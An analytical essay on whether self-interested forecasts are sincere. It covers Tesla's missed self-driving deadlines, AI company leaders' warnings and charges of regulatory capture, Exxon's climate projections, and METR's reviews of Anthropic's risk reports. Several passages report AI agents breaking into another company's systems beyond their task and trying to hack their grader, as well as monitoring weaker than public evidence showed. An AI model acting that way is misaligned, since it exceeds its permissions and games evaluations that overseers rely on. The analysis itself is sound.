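| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls, by the end of 2017 | 14 months | Missed by more than 8 years |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road "next year for sure" | 20 months | Missed; nearly 6 years late so far |
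| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 this year | 6 months | Missed; nearly 6 years late so far |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive themselves more reliably than a human this year | 11 months | Missed; nearly 5 years late so far |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy this year | 7 months | Missed; nearly 3 years late so far |
| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June | 5 months | Began in June with safety monitors on board; first rides without them 7 months late |
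| July 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year | 5 months | Missed; 11 months late so far |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US by the end of the year | 11 months | Open, with weeks left |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars by the middle of 2027 | 8 months | Open |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving that works "everywhere on Earth next year" | 13 months | Open |

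Tesla gave the October 2026 date on a call with investors. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) took it to mean the second quarter of 2027 and joked that the usual answer for the past decade had been "end of next year".

If a forecast is about right, the promised wait should shrink by a year every year. The wait Musk promised shrank at first, from about three years in October 2015 to "next year" in November 2018, but then it stopped shrinking. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he predicted some version of full self-driving by the end of that year, and his latest forecast is for next year.

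Someone who thinks a breakthrough could come at any time might honestly and rationally say "probably within a year" every year. But each miss should lower their confidence, and Musk's hasn't consistently fallen. He was "certain" in February 2019. In July 2023 he admitted he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. After Tesla's results in mid-2026 he sounded noticeably more cautious about robotaxis, according to *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* (Huang, 2026). Yet *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that on 3 December he told shareholders he was 99% confident about 2027.

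That forecast has a number, but Musk added that regulators would decide when people could use the technology, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). If a country bans driverless Teslas, outsiders will find it hard to check whether the software would have worked there.

Musk has met some deadlines. In June 2025 he said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on the 28th, and Tesla had done it by then. He also said production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, would start in April 2026, and it did, though very slowly. These were specific tasks, a few weeks or months away and largely under Tesla's control. The Austin launch was a similar task, and it was late by months rather than years.

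### What Tesla sold on the promise

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the software as an option that would improve over time. The option cost $3,000 at first, on top of a $5,000 driver-assistance package. Tesla raised the US price to $15,000 in 2022 and cut it to $8,000 in 2024, and new customers can now only subscribe. Musk had said that owners would be able to send their cars out to earn money as taxis. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, thinks this prospect persuaded a lot of people to pay. (Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has reviewed forecasts about self-driving cars, including his own, every year since 2018.)

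Investors bought shares on the same promise. Tesla raised more than $2 billion in 2019 after Musk's predictions about robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). Tesla might have raised much of that money without the predictions.

By Ehsan's figures, Tesla is worth $1.68 trillion today, about 196 times the profit that analysts expect for 2027, which implies a profit of about $8.6 billion. At a more ordinary 20 times earnings, Tesla would be worth about $170 billion. The other nine-tenths of its value depends on future growth. Driverless cars account for much of that growth, but Musk also promises humanoid robots, so we can't attribute all of it to self-driving.

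### What people inside Tesla knew

Musk's private forecasts aren't public, but two sets of records show what some people at Tesla knew when he spoke.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself to the company's headquarters. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that his team had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had to take over during test runs, and that a car hit a fence while trying to park itself (KSL, *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*). He said the aim was to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Fortune (2023) noted that Tesla and Musk mentioned none of these problems in the video or in public at the time.

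The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla’s self-driving capabilities* (2023) describes emails in which Musk dictated the video's opening text. In another passage, quoted by Carscoops, he told the team that it was fine to "hardcode" part of the demonstration because Tesla would replace it with real software later. He also wrote that he would be telling the world what the car "*will*" be able to do, not what it could do on delivery. But the video's text and his tweet, "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)", were both in the present tense.

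The testimony and emails show that the video misrepresented what the car could do and that Musk knew some of it might be hardcoded, but not that he disbelieved his forecast of a coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017. His plan to replace the hardcoded part suggests that he expected his engineers to build a system that worked without it, although he may just have been urging them on.

The second set of records comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. On 9 March DMV officials spoke to Tesla staff, including CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software. In a memo quoted by Claims Journal (2021), the officials wrote, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." They added that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and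 that Tesla couldn't say whether those rates would get it to Level 5 by the end of the year.

So Musk was highly confident in front of investors, while his company told a regulator that it didn't know. But the two statements came from different people, and nothing in the memo shows whether Moore had told Musk about his doubts. A sincere optimist would also extrapolate from recent progress. Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'* points out that it isn't clear which tweet Moore meant. He may have meant one about a promised download button rather than the year-end forecast.

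Tesla also had a reason to sound modest to the DMV, because California requires permits to test autonomous cars but not driver-assistance systems. Tesla's admission that it couldn't predict Level 5 is still useful evidence. Musk almost certainly learned of the memo once it became public in May 2021, and he made much the same forecast for 2022 and 2023.

### Who else named dates

Like Musk, carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms were predicting through 2017 that self-driving cars would arrive by 2022 at the latest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have come due, and he counts none as fulfilled, even late.

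| Company | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Its sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Nissan | In 2013, several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Missed |
| Ford | In 2016, a car without a steering wheel working as a taxi in 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up on its self-driving venture in 2022 |
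| Lyft | In 2016, most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| GM Cruise | In 2017, a taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Driverless rides for the public in San Francisco in 2022; GM suspended the service in 2023 and closed it in 2024 |
| Waymo | In 2018, up to 20,000 Jaguars for its service within two years of the start of production | About 4,000 vehicles of all kinds in October 2026 |

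Waymo missed dates too, but it has delivered the most. By September 2026 the public could use its driverless taxis in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It started the year in five and, by Brooks's account, had promised five more during 2026, so it exceeded that forecast months before the year ended. It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In California alone it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, although its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

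Waymo is still setting ambitious targets. It plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). In October, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported that the company also wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

Tesla is behind, but it now carries passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. About 34 million people live in those areas, a tenth of the US population, but Tesla serves only part of each. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have safety drivers. Musk had forecast a million robotaxis by 2020, but on 4 December Tesla had 1,958 registered in Texas, and not all of them were necessarily in use.

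Sceptics have also been wrong. Brooks predicted in 2018 that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked. By the start of 2025 he had admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't fully count it, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, which he says people believe happens every few miles. If it counts, the executives who said 2022 were closer than he was. In January 2026 he also wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel, but it was giving rides in Cybercabs by September.

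### Difficulty, optimism or selling

The difficulty of the problem explains much of the industry's record, because a car can perform well in a demonstration long before it is safe. Suppose a car would crash every 100 miles without human help, and its engineers double that distance every year. After three years it can go 800 miles between crashes, so a 20-mile demonstration will avoid a crash about 39 times in 40. But American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. At the same rate of progress, the car would need about nine more years to match them.

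Many companies at about the same time promised dates that proved too early, as we would expect if the problem was harder than it looked. But nearly all of them also stood to gain from an early date, so their shared error doesn't rule out that the dates were sales pitches. Their behaviour after the first missed dates is more informative. Ford and Lyft gave up their own programmes. Waymo started in a few places and added cities, which let it deliver a Level 4 service without first solving the problem of driving everywhere. Musk kept promising that cars able to drive everywhere would arrive within about a year.

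Tesla also had more to lose than the others by naming a later date. It had already sold the software to drivers, and its share price depended heavily on self-driving, whereas Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could fund its taxis with profits from search and cloud computing. This fits the view that Musk's dates were a way of selling, but the comparison rests on one company and one unusual man. Musk has also been over-optimistic about SpaceX's rockets. Brooks offered more cautious dates than Musk's for several of SpaceX's goals, and even those have so far proved too early. This suggests that Musk is optimistic in general, although he had a stake in SpaceX as well.

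His earlier forecasts are also inconclusive. In October 2014, two years before Tesla began selling the Full Self-Driving option, he expected people to be able to sleep in their cars by about 2023. By December 2015 he was saying 2017. The change could reflect a growing stake, but AI was also improving quickly at recognising images, which gave him an honest reason to bring the date forward.

The Cybercab is better evidence of sincerity. A car without a steering wheel is useless if the software doesn't work, and Tesla had registered more than 1,200 of them in Texas by early December. A company that privately thought driverless cars were a distant prospect would be unlikely to build them. But the cars are evidence of what Tesla believed in 2026, when its taxis were already driving themselves in several cities, and much weaker evidence of what Musk believed in 2019, when he promised a million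 robotaxis.

The difficulty of forecasting alone can't explain why Musk kept promising full self-driving within about a year. By the spring of 2022 he had missed at least four deadlines, and the DMV memo had made his engineers' doubts public. Either he gave that evidence too little weight, which would make his forecasts motivated beliefs, or he claimed more confidence than he had, and the public record fits both explanations.

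## Warnings of AI danger and the charge of self-interest

Nobody can check a warning that AI could kill everyone the way they can check Musk's deadlines once the dates pass. Critics who suspect the speakers of self-interest therefore have to argue from the speakers' conduct, mainly what they asked for and what they lost as a result.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked there for four months (Bode 2026, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*). Coxon thought there was a high chance that a superintelligent AI would escape human control and cause human extinction, and he called for a pause in development. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported him the same day and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

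*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared that Saturday. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although the break-in had nothing to do with their task, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. His plan would let companies keep training models but give them and outside evaluators more time to check each one.

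OpenAI made similar requests. Its representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and that the companies needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate them. According to ABC News, a spokesperson added that OpenAI had recently paused training its most advanced models. Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, said of the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff, "I think we should believe them."

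President Trump has called the risks of AI a hoax. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on 14 September, in a post quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said that he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would want to be regulated, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. That is a fair question, and the companies' critics have given several incompatible answers.

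### Advertising, distraction or capture

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of danger help sell AI, because a machine that could end humanity must be extremely powerful and so worth an enormous investment. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it.

Others think the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) calls the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Atal Ahmadzai, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that if people hear that an AI "went rogue" at Hugging Face, they may stop asking which managers chose the goals and the inadequate safeguards.

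The remaining answer is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airline in 40 years. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants would like to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the word "capture" because he thinks big business created the rules and so already controls them.

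These charges predict different conduct:

| Charge | What the companies should do if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Stress how capable their models are and say little about models that disobey | Warnings that put off customers or investors |
| Distraction | Warn when anger over present harms rises, and resist liability for those harms | Accepting liability for harm already done |
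| Regulatory capture | Ask for rules that cost rivals more than themselves | Backing rules that cost the leading companies most |

Amodei's essay seems poorly suited to advertising Anthropic, which sells agents to businesses. He described agents attacking strangers and trying to cheat their grader, and said that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened at Anthropic. A salesman would presumably have emphasised the agents' power and left out their disobedience. His main example was a rival's failure, which fits the charge of self-interest, but it was also the worst incident by his account, so an honest author would probably have picked it too.

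The timing is weak evidence of distraction. Coxon's resignation came four days before the essay and explains its date at least as well as the opposition to data centres does. The companies did take advantage of the resignation, as the Associated Press found that they saw his post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Their response to claims for damages would be a better test. Karpf cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission, which she once led, could do much more under its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

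Lennard says her point holds whatever the executives believe. If so, it is a claim about the warnings' effect on public debate, and a sincere warning could have the same effect as an insincere one.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave an explanation of why businesses sometimes welcome regulation, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from the laws because the legal shops had to close.

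Warnings of AI danger can serve a company's interests without anyone lying. In the "Baptists and bootleggers" account of regulation, Baptists sincerely support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, while bootleggers profit from the ban and can keep quiet. An AI company's chief executive may be both at once, with a sincere fear of AI and a business that would profit from restricting it. His speeches would sound the same whether he was motivated by fear or profit, so the details of the rule he wants are more informative. A bootlegger would favor closing shops on Sunday but oppose a law that actually stopped people drinking.

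Several rules could favour the largest AI companies:

| Rule | How it could help them | What would reduce the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators | The cost is much the same for a small company as for a large one | Exempting companies below a certain size |
| Limits on the pace of progress | The leader keeps its lead | A ceiling that lets rivals catch up |
| Licences, or bans on openly released models | Free competitors disappear | Exempting less capable open models |
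| Export controls on chips | Chinese rivals fall behind | A reciprocal agreement with China |

If audits cost $20 million a year, they would equal 0.03% of revenue for a company taking in $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was in September, and 20% for a start-up taking in $100 million. Exempting the start-up removes the large company's advantage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's September plan was also addressed to "frontier" companies, meaning those with the most advanced models. This narrow scope counts against the simplest capture argument, that large companies use safety rules to crush start-ups, but it does not show how the rules would affect competition among the large companies.

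Rules that slow AI development could either lengthen or erase a leading company's advantage. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule makes both work at half speed, the rival will need 12 months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead doubles. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond that level, the rival catches up in six months. Amodei asked for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which sounds more like the first rule, and wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

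Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He argues that the government would require rivals to adopt tests Anthropic already runs, and that the evaluators inside Anthropic would be paid too little, compared with its staff, to stay independent for long. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He adds that evaluators admitted voluntarily lack the legal backing that supervisors inside banks have. This objection applies less to the full plan, since Amodei asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators too. A company that had adopted its tests because it thought they prevented disasters would also want everyone else to adopt them.

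AI companies can also have influence that doesn't depend on any particular rule. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026), they can shape the law because they control information officials need. A regulator who learns about dangerous models mainly from the companies building them is in the same position as the investor in the cheap-talk model.

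### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, wrote in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) that all three stories are "clearly false" and gave three arguments.

One argument is that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half put the risk that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, who both began warning the public in 2023.

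The survey is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. A professor gains nothing from Anthropic's share sale, though she may gain if people think her field is important. But the survey doesn't quite establish Alexander's claim, because he gives no separate figures for researchers with and without company ties. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. The question he quotes has no deadline, so a 10% answer is a milder forecast than Hubinger's 10% within a decade. Hinton is also less independent than Alexander suggests, since he worked for Google until he began his public warnings.

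Karpf (2026), *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, raises a different objection. Karpf accepts that insiders like Hubinger believe what they say, but thinks we shouldn't believe them. He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked each other into extreme conclusions and depend on the community for their careers, fortunes and romances. That could well produce motivated beliefs, but it's a poor explanation of the survey, because over half of 1,580 conference speakers can't plausibly be Rationalists. The way people came to a belief also doesn't show that it is wrong.

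Alexander also argues that the leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who wasn't working in technology at the time, debated how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said he hoped that organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies working with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI president Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors.

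This is the strongest part of the reply. Amodei held his view before he had the stake, so by the tests of sincerity set out earlier, the stake can't have produced it. His 2017 proposal also resembles the later steps of his 2026 plan, and a colleague who cared about winning saw no commercial use for it. This record is hard to reconcile with Ahmadzai's description of the industry's fearmongering as "sudden". But the fear was commercially useful as early as 2015, when, as Seymour points out, it was part of the case for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, another AI company. The evidence is also mostly about Amodei. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience but says the same can't be said of Altman or Musk.

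Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI. In September 2026 he wrote that it "had made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023, but by the time he wrote it was ahead and had more to gain from a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions. His explanation is reasonable, but commercial interest would explain the timing equally well.

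Finally, Alexander says that if these plots were real they would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has some force, since AI shares fell after the warnings, and the president, whose government would have to grant the favourable rules, called the danger a hoax. But Karpf cites the columnist Matt Levine's view that Altman's talk of world-ending technology is a very good sales pitch, and Anthropic's share sale two months later went well. Companies also try foolish schemes, so a plan's apparent foolishness is some evidence that nobody adopted it, but weaker evidence than a record of the speaker's views from 2013.

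### The other side's interests

Alexander has a stake in this argument, because his own backup plan needs people to trust the AI companies that take safety seriously. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) proposes that, if governments fail to agree on a pause, those companies should get as far ahead as possible and then use their lead to do safety research. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same as openly racing to dominate, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build the dangerous thing first. His objection applies even if everyone is sincere, since the justification for racing is a sincere fear of AI.

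Safety organisations raise money and gain influence when people think the danger is great. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) defends people who warn about AI but concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the message and deserve scepticism. Even resigning may cost an employee less than it seems. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic, but employees usually earn their shares over several years, so after four months most of that would have been future pay. Karpf expected him to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Leaving was still a sacrifice if Anthropic would have paid more. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is clearer because, when he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

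Safety groups have also had reasons to keep quiet. The essay *What just happened?* criticises the safety community from within for its reluctance, until recently, to challenge AI companies. If that criticism is right, part of the community's bias favoured the companies, and a reader who discounted every statement from a safety group would miss that.

Sceptics of AI danger also have audiences to please. Bode's article on doomsday panic opens by asking readers to buy a subscription. *Jacobin* sells subscriptions to socialists, who presumably like to read that a capitalist's warning is a sales pitch. (Alexander's readers like his conclusions too.) Yann LeCun, the third godfather of AI, says he isn't worried, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

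Investors, chip sellers and a government that relies on AI for growth have the most to lose from a slowdown. Sacks comes from venture capital, and Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the attacks on safety advocates. Fewer training runs would mean fewer chips sold, so a chip maker that says the danger is small has a motive at least as plain as Anthropic's. If we dismiss Amodei's forecast because he could profit from it, we have to dismiss the claims of a "hoax" and a "Doomer Industrial Complex" on the same grounds, and we are left with no information about the danger. The survey of academics is more useful than either side's claims.

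### Sincere, and still to the speaker's advantage

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. Even critics reject that idea, including Seymour, who doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith. The weaker claim that warnings work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it, is still plausible. So is the distraction charge, if it is only about effects. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger, because the rules that companies propose can favour them even if they believe every word of the warning.

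Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, gives an explanation that fits most of the facts. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk are each sincerely worried about safety, but even more worried that one of the others will win, and that each believes the world would be best served if his own company won. This would explain why spending on computing power kept growing while they talked about slowing down. Cowen treats that spending as the real test, and Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, also saw no substantive sign in September that Anthropic was reining in its own development. OpenAI's pause in training is evidence of restraint, if it was long enough to set the company back.

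A sincere speaker can also choose when to speak and what to emphasise. Amodei may have believed everything in his essay and still have published it when it would help Anthropic most, or proposed only remedies that Anthropic could accept. This wouldn't strictly be strategic misreporting if his forecast matched his belief, but it would still mislead a reader who assumed that he had listed the best remedies rather than the most convenient ones.

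Evan Greer, the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, takes roughly this view in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She doesn't trust the executives but wants strict regulation anyway. She argues that lawmakers should listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and should address the harm without "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation that isn't left to Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither argument depends on what Amodei privately believes.

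Amodei's motives would be clearer if he supported a rule that made Anthropic lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposes legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Those limits would hurt Anthropic while it is in front if they held back only the fastest company, but would protect it if they slowed every company by the same proportion.

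## Playing down capability and risk to avoid scrutiny

Companies can also mislead people by making a product sound safer or weaker than they believe it is. The best-documented example is the oil company Exxon. In 2015 journalists found memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause dramatic warming before 2050. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) then measured how accurate the company's own forecasts had been.

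### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

They collected all known warming projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and published papers. They compared these with the temperatures that followed, both by date and after adjusting for the actual rise in carbon dioxide. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in academic and government models of the time. The scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age.

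In public, the company sounded much less sure. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections came from unproven models or "sheer speculation". In a 2023 press release from PIK, Rahmstorf's institute, Supran accused the company of exaggerating uncertainties and feigning ignorance about whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable (*New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*).

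ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge praised its staff's diligence. But that case concerned what Exxon had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, so the judge didn't decide whether the company's public statements about the science matched its research. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a critic of the company, helped pay for the 2023 study, but anyone can check the projections against recorded temperatures.

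The study establishes what Exxon's scientists had concluded, but not what Raymond believed. The scientists had briefed managers on warming in the early 1980s, so he probably knew of their findings, though he may have persuaded himself not to trust them.

### Why understatement is harder to catch

Decades passed before a leak exposed the gap between ExxonMobil's research and its public statements. People can usually spot an exaggerated forecast sooner, because it names something that should happen by a certain date. Someone who plays down a risk predicts that nothing will happen, and usually nothing does. A company might privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% a year while telling the public that the risk is "very low". If its private estimate is accurate, there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe, in which case the company will seem to have been right.

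A company can also understate a danger without saying anything false, by leaving out its most worrying test result or describing a doubling as "significant". If it doesn't try very hard to find out what a model can do, it can truthfully report a low score. When a company exaggerates, customers will eventually want to see the product work, but nobody outside the company can make the same check on an unreleased model that it says is too weak to worry about.

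### One speaker with two audiences

Companies that play down their capabilities to regulators often also want to impress investors. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons published a simple model of cheap talk that shows when a speaker is more honest addressing two audiences together than addressing each separately.

Suppose an AI company knows whether its new model is powerful or weak. If investors think the model is powerful, they will invest more. The extra money is worth $10 billion to a company with a powerful model, but only $4 billion to a company with a weak one, which has less use for it. A regulator who thinks the model is powerful will order inspections that cost the company $6 billion, whether the model is powerful or weak.

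In private, the company would always tell investors that its model is powerful and the regulator that it is weak, so neither would learn anything. In public, it has to give both the same answer. Claiming to have a powerful model gains it $4 billion if the claim is true but would lose it $2 billion if the model is weak, so it tells the truth in either case. Its honesty depends on the cost of inspections. If they cost $3 billion, the company would always say the model is powerful, and if they cost $12 billion, it would always say the model is weak.

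A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Suppose the company gains $1 billion from telling an outside evaluator the truth, because he will find flaws that it can fix. In private, it will be honest with him. But if the regulator is also listening, a company with a powerful model would lose $5 billion overall by admitting that the model is powerful, so it says the model is weak. We would then expect its confidential reports to be franker than its public ones.

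### A survey of 16 employees

The evaluation group METR has compared some of Anthropic's public reports on the risks of its models with nonpublic material. The February 2026 report said Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

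Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this. But the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have counted as a no. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged all five to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had misread the question or become more doubtful on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no too.

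METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk. Some of the other 11 respondents may also have misread the question, and nobody asked them. The survey's wording also favored a no, because it described the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". Both choices would tend to make the model look weaker, but people who sincerely expected the answer to be no could have made them.

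METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 report fits the model with two audiences more closely, because METR could read both the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which could equally mean 1.2.

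The public sentence did match Anthropic's best guess, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. However, the sentence omitted how close the judgment was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold of a doubling.

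METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, in which Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but let them publish it without redactions.

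METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive.

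Those reasons are plausible, so we can't treat the missing evidence as an admission, the way investors can when a company hides a test score for no good reason. They are also hard to test, because a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would give the same ones. However, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion, which was more alarming than the company's own wording in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let someone check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

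### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, lists levels of capability that call for stronger precautions. A company that writes such a policy also tests its own models against it, so it has a reason to find that they fall just short, especially when crossing a threshold has more serious consequences. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

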